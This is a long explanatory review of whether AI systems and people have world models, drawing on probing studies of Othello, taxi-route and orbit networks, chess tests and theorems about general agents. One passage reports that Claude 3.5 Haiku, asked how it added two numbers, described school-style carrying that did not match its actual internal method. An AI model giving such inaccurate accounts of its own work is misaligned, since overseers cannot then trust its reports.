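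Defenders of the physics engine often blame such errors on artificial tasks. Croom and Firestone (2024) therefore used familiar objects in *Tangled Physics*, asking people which of two simple knots would better withstand a pull. The knots looked alike but differed greatly in strength. In the first of five experiments, 49 people judged 144 pairs of photographs, and their choices did not follow the knots' real strengths. The errors persisted with videos and diagrams. In the last experiment, people could correctly identify how the strings crossed and still misjudge which knot would hold. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reports that people exaggerate how much an object's weight affects how fast it falls, even when they hold the objects themselves.

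Battaglia and colleagues accept that people may fall back on rules when a simulation would take too long, so the two sides disagree partly about how often people use each. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* presents evidence that the mind has a separate resource for physical reasoning, but allows that it might consist of general rules instead of a simulator. If people get by on a large and patchy collection of rules of thumb, then a language model with its own patchy collection may not lack any distinctive mechanism, even if its mistakes look different from people's.

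### What people bring to a new task

An understanding of physics is one of several ingredients that *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposes to explain how people learn so much from so little. The paper uses the example of Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A Google DeepMind network trained on 924 hours of the game scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

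Intuitive physics lets a new player see solid objects moving on steady paths, while the network receives only pixels. Intuitive psychology lets the player learn from the expert. If the expert keeps dodging the birds, the player can infer that birds are probably dangerous without dying first. Players also form a causal model of what makes the igloo grow and what ends a life, so they can pursue goals the game never rewarded, such as losing as fast as possible or beating a friend by only a few points. Learning to learn means experience with earlier problems makes the next one easier. Lake and colleagues add compositionality, the ability to build new ideas from familiar parts, which helps people recognise and redraw an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once.

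Lake and colleagues take no position on whether these ingredients are innate. They report that by two months babies expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another, but two months leaves time for some learning, as Byrnes would point out. Some of the evidence about babies' intuitive psychology has also weakened. The paper cites experiments in which babies a few months old distinguish characters that hinder others from neutral ones. In 2024, 37 laboratories published a replication of a well-known experiment of this kind, in which babies choose between a helper and a hinderer. About half the babies chose the helper, as they would by chance.

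The list describes what people can do but not how the brain does it, so it is equally consistent with a single learning method and with a dozen special-purpose ones. The comparison with the Frostbite network is also out of date. That network started from nothing, which the paper says people never do. Language models don't start from nothing either, and GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games shows that such a model can now learn an unfamiliar game in few moves. The claim that AI still lacks one of these ingredients therefore needs a newer example to support it.

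### Can people think without language?

Language models learn mainly from text, so it matters how much human thinking depends on language. Much of adult thinking doesn't depend on it. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues use brain scans to find the areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. In 2011 they reported that these areas respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, hold things in memory or listen to music.

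Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with damage to their language areas who could not reliably tell from a sentence who had done what to whom. They could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* adds that people who can't speak after a stroke in these areas may still play chess or compose symphonies. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin finished his fifth symphony after strokes that had severely damaged his speech and comprehension.

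These people all had language before they lost it, so their cases can't show that thought would develop normally without it. Evidence from deaf signers in Nicaragua suggests that it might not. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that older signers, whose version of Nicaraguan Sign Language had few words for mental states, did poorly on tests of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. Over the next two years they learned more of those words, and their scores improved.

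Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, applies the separation of language from thought to AI. He distinguishes formal competence, knowing how a language works, from functional competence, which combines language with reasoning, social understanding and a model of the world. He argues that language models have formal competence but fall far short on functional competence. Even GPT-2, a small model by current standards, can predict activity in the brain's language areas. In his view, intelligence begins with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it. Mice have this ability, and children have it before they can talk.

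The brain evidence supports only part of this argument. It shows that fluent language and good reasoning can occur separately, so fluency alone is poor evidence of intelligence. It doesn't show that a network trained on language can learn only what the brain's language areas do. Those areas don't need to do arithmetic because other parts of the brain can. A language model has no other parts to rely on, and its training rewards it for predicting the next line of a proof and, later, for getting answers right. Tenenbaum also points to the uneven results of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 scored 100% on a very hard contest for American high-school students but under 75% on one for third and fourth graders. That would be strange for a person, but a system that merely processed language would be unlikely to get full marks on the harder contest.

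Tenenbaum's alternative gives the language model a smaller role. In one prototype, it translates a description of red and yellow blocks on a table into a short program that represents the scene. A physics engine then runs the program several times to predict which blocks would fall if somebody bumped the table. The predictions match people's judgments almost as closely as the original simulation's do when both it and people work from pictures. A later prototype builds a small model for each new question, such as how strong a canoeist must be to win a race while sick with a stomach virus, and comes closer to people's answers than a language model does alone. Both prototypes are preliminary, and researchers have written at least part of the code in each area. The prototypes also blur the contrast Tenenbaum wants to draw, because a language model that can write and run a simulation whenever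 it needs one can build an explicit world model.

Cognitive maps, planning with a learned model, and the separation of adult language from much other thinking are well established. The mental physics engine is one theory among several, and so is the idea that the hippocampus chooses routes by running through them in advance. All of this research concerns models that a brain already has. It covers much less about how the brain learns them, which is where Byrnes thinks the undiscovered method lies.

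## Do language models already have world models?

Neuroscientists looked for the rat's map by recording its place cells and by blocking its usual path to see where it went instead. Researchers now use similar methods on neural networks. Some examine the activity inside a network for a representation of the world that its training data describe. Others put the network in unfamiliar situations and check whether its answers all fit one consistent world. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about the same network. Much of the clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on a single game or kind of route, because researchers then know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

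### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

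*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small language-model-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only the names of the squares played, in order, and learned to predict the next one. It was given no description of the board, not even that F4 is next to F5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not simply memorised games. A second network, trained without any games that opened on C5 (a quarter of the possibilities), still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

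They then built a probe, a small separate network trained to read one kind of information from a larger network's activity. They trained it on the Othello network's activity after each move, paired with the correct contents of every square, and tested it on activity it had not seen. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello network, so the best probe was not just computing the board by itself.

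Finally, the researchers edited the network's internal board. If the probe read a white disc on E6, for example, they adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe read a black one, without changing the list of moves. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so a network that uses this board should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited version. Across 1,000 test positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce.

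A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network stored the board in a simpler form than Li and colleagues' results had suggested. Li and colleagues had labelled the pieces black and white, and they needed a fairly complicated probe because a weighted sum of the network's activity got at least 20% of squares wrong. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, a weighted sum got 99.6% of squares right. This way of storing the board makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves. The result also shows that researchers can miss a representation by looking for it in the terms that come naturally to them.

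In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

The network doesn't seem to work out the board the way a person would. With only eight layers, it cannot replay a sixty-move game one move at a time. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, concludes that the network probably uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One commenter suggested that this may be close to the best a network of this design can do. Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game, the network often settles on the legal moves before it has the whole board right, perhaps because a nearly full board allows shortcuts. But editing the network's internal board also changed the moves it chose late in the game, so it seems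 to use both the board and the shortcuts.

### Maps of places and dates

Ordinary language models contain something like maps. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of about 40,000 places around the world and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activity its name produced in the model. For the largest model, the predictions had an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average location every time. R² was 0.86 for places in the United States but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. Probes could also estimate when historical figures had died, with an R² of 0.84.

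The probe might supply some of this geography itself. If the model's activity recorded only which country a place is in, a probe could learn a typical latitude and longitude for each country during training and put every French town in the middle of France. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of a probe's training data, then tested the probe on them. Probes trained this way put the places in roughly the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not in the right position. Errors more than doubled compared with places in countries included in training, but stayed well below the level expected by chance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

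Even a perfect probe shows only that a network's activity contains information, which may play no part in the network's answer. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the answer changes too, as Li and colleagues did.

Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the researchers found activity representing Texas in its intermediate steps. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. This shows that the model used an intermediate fact about the world. Using such a fact still falls far short of predicting what would happen if somebody acted on that world, and Gurnee and Tegmark likewise describe their maps only as ingredients of a world model.

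Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026 that some researchers think vision and language models are converging on one way of representing the world as they become more powerful. If these researchers are right, what the representations share can't come from a peculiarity of text, because the vision models learned from images.

### The taxi that could not take a detour

The best-known evidence against world models in such networks comes from a study of imaginary taxi rides in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on rides, each given as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southeast. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random ones. On new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Both networks almost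 always chose legal next turns.

Vafa and colleagues argue that choosing legal next steps is weak evidence of a world model. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, every column is a legal choice until one fills up. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, would choose legally in more than 99% of positions.

A stricter test compares two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination ahead. The taxi is in the same situation either way, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50, where 1 is perfect.

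The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that the network still completed legally.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
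| Network trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes that the network trained on random rides produced. Their map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. The *New Scientist* feature that Jiang adapted gives the usual explanation, that such a system has only descriptions of journeys and no mental map.

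For the network trained on random routes, that explanation was wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they fed in the representation of one intersection and a legal turn, the representation of the correct next intersection increased more than any other for 77% of streets.

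The network also used the map. In one experiment, the researchers chose two corners that were each one move from the destination but required different turns. With the taxi at one corner, they edited the network's internal activity to represent the other. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then made the turn that was right for the other corner, which it never did without the edit. The network also had something like a compass pointing to the destination. When the researchers fixed this compass to north, the taxi went north.

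The network made mistakes because it represented more than 4,500 intersections in a small, shared set of numbers, so their patterns overlapped. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current corner weakened and the pattern for a wrong corner could take over. The network then chose a turn that was legal at a different corner. Such situations were rare in training, where rides typically started nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of successful rides on the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%.

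Whether a network has a bad map or sometimes misreads a good one matters a great deal for the claim that such networks lack a mechanism, even if it makes little difference to a passenger. A network that sometimes misreads a good map may need only better training data. The network trained on shortest routes did much worse. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% of intersections to the same standard. Its training data contained few, if any, examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. So the same kind of network, trained in the same way to predict the next turn, learned a good map from one set of rides and a poor one from another.

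### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

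They trained a network of 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had already been predicting orbits from masses and distances, it should have picked this up easily. Instead its forces were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got nonsense, such as a force that depended on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses, and a different formula for each of five samples. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

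Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. When they trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It seemed to track only what was useful for predicting moves. But other results in the same study are more favourable. A network that had already learned to predict Othello moves could learn to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network without that training. It must have learned something about the board that was useful for more than legal moves.

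The orbit network also failed partly because of how its positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the network never formed an accurate map of space, and without one it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. When they gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

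To get to Newton, they also had to restrict the network to the two most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's motion follows

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The last two positions are enough to work out everything except the acceleration, which comes from gravity. A network given a long stretch of orbit can continue the ellipse without representing a force, but when the network was restricted to two positions, it did represent one. This shows that an ordinary network can learn Newton's law. However, the researchers already knew that law when they chose the restriction, and nobody looking for an unknown law would have that advantage.

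Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. They did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in all three models' training text, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied.

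### How a patchwork of rules can pass

A system can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the problem. In The Yale Review, Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training photographs of malignant lesions. Testing the network on similar photographs would not reveal this.

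The 2024 taxi study includes a comparable result for GPT-4, a much larger model than the taxi networks. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 for consistency, where 1 is perfect.

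But some patchworks work very well. When the Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out that it must end in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Its real method is odd, but it works for sums the model has never seen. The more situations a set of rules covers correctly, the less it matters whether we call it a world model. There is even a theorem that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its surroundings. The worry about a patchwork is that nobody knows which situations its rules don't cover until the system fails in one of them.

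### Marcus's argument from chess

In a June 2025 essay, Gary Marcus argued that the central weakness of language models is their failure to build robust world models. By a world model he means a stable internal record, kept up to date, of the things in some part of the world. An ordinary chess program has one because it stores the position and updates it after every move. Language models can recite the rules of chess and discuss famous openings, but they make illegal moves. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Marcus wrote that the problem remained, citing tests by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher.

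*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, which answers an earlier version of the argument, suggests that people don't have clean world models either, but messy patterns of thought that merely approximate the ideal when they work well. A five-year-old who was asked some of Marcus's test questions did only a little better than the language model. This is a fair reason not to treat mistakes as proof that a system lacks a world model, but adults who know the rules of chess rarely make illegal moves, and adults are the relevant comparison for AI systems meant to do adults' jobs.

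The taxi network suggests a stronger reply, since it made illegal moves while using an accurate map. Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that networks trained only on records of chess games also develop an internal representation of the board that researchers can read. An illegal move therefore shows that a model lost track of the game at that point, but it doesn't establish that the model lacks a representation of the board, let alone that its design prevents one.

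These failures have continued. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post signed "jonathan", discusses ChessBench, a test of language models' chess, and places the models barely at novice level. The post's summary, which Claude wrote, attributes their illegal moves to losing track of the board. That is only a guess, because a model that has an internal board but misreads it could make the same illegal moves.

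Small errors matter more when a task has many steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method called RAP, in which a language model predicts the result of each possible step and a search program compares them. Using RAP, a fairly small model planned better than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step. But according to the survey, these predictions become much less accurate as the sequence gets longer. If each step were 99% reliable and errors were independent, a model would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

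A language model that can run code can write a short program that stores the board, which would give it the kind of record that Marcus asks for. He could reasonably see this as support for his view that neural networks need to work with older, rule-based software. But if a model can write that software whenever it needs it, developers don't have to discover a new mechanism first.

### Space and physics

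Rooms and moving objects are harder to write down than chess positions, and models of 2024 and 2025 did badly with them. In December 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues published VSI-Bench, more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two objects are or which way to turn on a given route. People averaged about 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45%. Asking models to reason step by step in words did not help overall, but asking Gemini to lay out a map of the room first improved its judgments of distance, which suggests that it could extract more of the layout than it normally used.

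In June 2025 Meta researchers released IntPhys 2, a test that uses videos of possible and impossible events. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish behind a screen or pass through something solid. People were almost always right about which events were possible, but most models did no better than chance on complex scenes.

These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is more recent evidence. It is hard to see how the model could have mastered unfamiliar games in so few moves without predicting the results of its actions. But those games are deterministic, whereas a person clearing a crowded table has to deal with friction, hidden objects and unpredictable interruptions.

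### What is richer about a person's model?

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that the strange unevenness of language models' mistakes shows that any world models they have are "not like ours". In one of her examples, researchers at Apple took a word problem about a boy picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Some models subtracted five from the total. A person who pictured the kiwis would be unlikely to do that, since the small ones still count toward the total.

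She traces the difference to how people learn. They have bodies, they are curious, and they constantly do things to the world to see what happens, while a language model first learns by predicting text that others wrote. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, but a model trained that way on mathematics and code still has no experience of handling physical objects.

Flexibility may be another difference. In a 2024 Science News article, *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, Mitchell describes human concepts as mental models that let people predict the results of actions even in new situations. She and Martha Lewis tested this with letter puzzles. For example, if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*. People could still solve such puzzles when the alphabet was reordered, but the GPT models of the time often could not. Taylor Webb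 and colleagues replied that GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code to track the letters' positions, so it had apparently understood the puzzles but had trouble counting.

In the feature that Jiang adapted, Tenenbaum gives a longer list of differences. He says that people reason about causes at several levels of abstraction, form hypotheses, model what others are thinking, and can recombine all this in a new setting. He doubts that bigger world models will be enough to reproduce it. Danijar Hafner, who led development of a Google DeepMind system with an explicit world model, adds that people can think about how events will unfold over a long period without simulating every fraction of a second. For example, someone planning to move house in June can think through the move without imagining each footstep.

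Mitchell also thinks that current AI has little sense of what it does and doesn't know. This matters for planning, because a driver who knows they are unsure whether a bridge is open can check before setting out. But Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that large language models could estimate fairly well the probability that their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. The models did this less well on unfamiliar kinds of task.

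People's models aren't better in every way. Most people have never heard of most of the places on Gurnee and Tegmark's map, and people who have poured drinks all their lives still misjudge how far a glass must tilt. But people can use the same model for many purposes. Someone who knows a town well can walk to the station, direct a stranger there, sketch the route and work out another way when the road floods.

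## Must an agent that pursues goals well have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its surroundings that predicts the effects of its actions. They also showed how to work out those predictions from the agent's choices alone.

Their definition of a world model is fairly demanding, since the model must give the approximate probability of each possible next state for every state of the world and every action. A record of the current state, such as the Othello network's internal representation of the board, would not be enough.

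### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. It has at least two actions, and their effects have fixed probabilities.

A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the living room, and returning to the charger. It can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of items on its longest list.

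The agent can be imperfect, but on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and p̂ the estimate obtained from the agent's choices. Then

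|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Making the goals about 100 times deeper therefore cuts the largest possible error to a tenth. A high failure rate raises that maximum, but deeper goals can offset the increase. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it does better than a hopeless agent on deep enough goals.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so only its choice of button matters.

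| *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green succeeds (at most *k* openings) | 3% | 15% | 38% | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Red succeeds (more than *k* openings) | 97% | 85% | 62% | 35% | 15% | 5% |

The researcher repeats the offer with increasing values of *k*. A perfect robot presses red until *k* reaches 3, then switches to green. The researcher subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10, or 25%. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 30 and the estimate is 29.5%.

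A worse robot might achieve only half the best possible chance of success. With ten pushes, it could switch between 2 and 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 15% to 35%. With 100 pushes, it has to switch between 28 and 32, which narrows the range to 27.5–31.5%. The researcher can repeat the procedure for every other action and outcome to complete the model.

An agent can be very competent by the theorem's standard and still know nothing about unlikely outcomes, including disastrous ones. Suppose a different door jams once in a thousand pushes. There is a 90% chance that it won't jam at all in 100 pushes, and a robot that believed it never jammed would make the same choices as one that knew the true figure.

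Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The researchers had built these agents with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model, but not that an agent built without one will acquire one.

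### Why short-sighted agents don't need a model

An agent whose goals all concern the next step only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the left-hand door opens more often than the right-hand one, the agent should push the left, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices on such goals aren't enough to narrow the range of possible values for any single probability. In the extreme case where every action has the same effects, all choices are equally good, so the agent's choices give no information about how likely those effects are.

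This supports the complaint by Vafa and colleagues that choosing legal next turns is weak evidence that a taxi network has a map.

Having only one goal also limits what an agent must know, even if it pursues that goal for a long time. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* calculates how much an observer with no prior knowledge of the world could learn from the choices of an agent that maximises a single reward. The agent has to pick the right action in each state, so the answer in bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, or about 46 bits for 20 states and five actions. A full model of such a world could need 1,900 separate probabilities, so 46 bits would leave nearly all of it unknown.

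### The good regulator theorem

People often support the claim that intelligence needs a world model by citing *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently.

A regulator is something that controls a system, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a house. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. If a thermostat sometimes turns the heating on when it is cold outside and sometimes doesn't, the house ends up at different temperatures. The thermostat could make the temperature more predictable by favouring one response. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. If several actions would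 produce that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one, so its action depends only on the state of the system, a relationship Conant and Ashby called a model.

But a rule such as "if cold, turn the heating on" doesn't predict anything. The theorem even allows a rule that prescribes the same action in every state, as Richens and colleagues point out. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) argues that this definition of a model is so broad that the theorem is no evidence that agents need one. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a house that is always freezing has a predictable temperature. The title also overstates the result, because the proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated ones might do equally well.

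John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed several repairs, beginning with *Fixing the good regulator theorem*. In his strongest version, the regulator must decide what information to keep before it learns which of many possible goals it will have. If those goals are varied enough, it must keep everything it has observed about the system's state. A different repair, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), covers every good regulator, but the regulator's model may be trivial. Under this theorem, whether a regulator has a model also depends partly on how an observer chooses to describe the system.

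Wentworth and Richens et al. both get a more interesting model by requiring an agent to handle many goals. Richens et al. add predictions that anyone can check against what happens.

### Agents trained without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning looks like a counterexample. A model-free agent learns which actions tend to be rewarded, much as the habitual players did in Daw's game, and its designers give it no component for predicting what will happen. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could keep looking at the world instead of building a model of it. Some model-free agents now handle a wide range of tasks.

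"Model-free" describes how engineers build and train an agent, though, and doesn't settle what the agent learns. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that learn a value for each action, which is roughly the total future reward to expect after taking it. These values follow the rule

value of an action = average of (next reward + γ × value of the next state)

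where γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An agent normally experiences where its actions lead and uses the rule to learn the values. Letcher and colleagues start from the values an agent has already learned and use the rule in reverse, to find out where its actions must lead.

One goal may not be enough for this. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the only reward is at the exit of a maze. A room three steps from the exit is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. If two rooms are both three steps away, you can't tell from the values which of them a door leads to. But the rooms will probably be at different distances from some other destination, so an agent that has also learned to go there can tell them apart.

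Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models from agents in a small grid of four rooms. One goal was enough when each move always had the same result, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when it could be teleported at random. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four kinds of target position and extracted its model. New controllers trained entirely inside that model were nearly as good as possible at rotating the arm at a chosen speed, a task the original agent had never practised.

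However, the researchers extracted the model with a separate program. They did not show that the original agent could have used its own knowledge in this way.

Better evidence that an agent uses a world model comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that had not been given a search program or a model of the game. They found that it represented sequences of future moves and their effects on the boxes. In one case, it planned to push a box up, right and then down to a target.

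### How rich does the model have to be?

An agent needs a model only of the things its goals depend on. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out a range of language instructions must have partial world models, which cover the actions relevant to those instructions. In table-top robot tasks, planning with partial models led to higher rewards than planning with full ones. An AI system that is good at software but poor at organising projects could therefore have an accurate model of software and a bad model of projects.

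An agent that achieves every goal in the theorem may still be unable to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that even perfect transition probabilities are generally not enough to answer them. If two drugs each cure half of patients, for example, those rates don't determine whether someone cured by the first would also have recovered on the second. Mitchell's driver, who wonders what would have happened if the car had not stopped, may need a richer model than the theorem guarantees.

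Nayebi also relaxes the theorem's assumptions. The agent may choose at random and only has to do well on average over the test goals. When it can't see everything, it must remember any differences in its past that would change the right choice. For example, a robot that needs to know whether it locked a door it can no longer see will succeed less often if it acts the same way in either case.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to such agents, but the goals in the proof are artificial. After an informed first choice, like the choice of button above, an agent can achieve them by moving at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach the right state often enough. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized. Real jobs have deadlines,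 and few require something like a door opening at most three times in ten.

These proofs don't require the world model to be explicit, separate from the rest of the agent, or similar to anything in a brain. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, although looking up an action involves no planning. *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* suggests that in a real network, modelling the world and deciding what to do may be thoroughly intermixed.

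Richens and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent will have to learn a model anyway. But a developer could equally take it as a reason not to, because any training that produces a general enough agent will also have produced a model. In the simplified worlds it covers, the theorem rules out an agent that is broadly competent at long tasks and has no world model at all. It has little bearing on Byrnes's claim about the brain's learning method, because it applies to agents that have already learned. Two agents could have equally good models even if one needed an afternoon of experience to acquire them and the other a thousand years.

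## What have systems built around an explicit world model achieved?

Engineers who build an explicit world model know their system has one, but they still have to show that it is useful. Some have used learned models to play games, either by searching through possible moves or by training on experience that the model simulates. LeCun's colleagues have used theirs to control robot arms. Some companies build models that generate video that responds to a user's actions.

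### Planning without the rules

A chess program normally plans using the rules of chess, which determine the position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind system that must instead learn the consequences of moves from experience. It uses three learned functions. The first turns recent observations, such as board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end.

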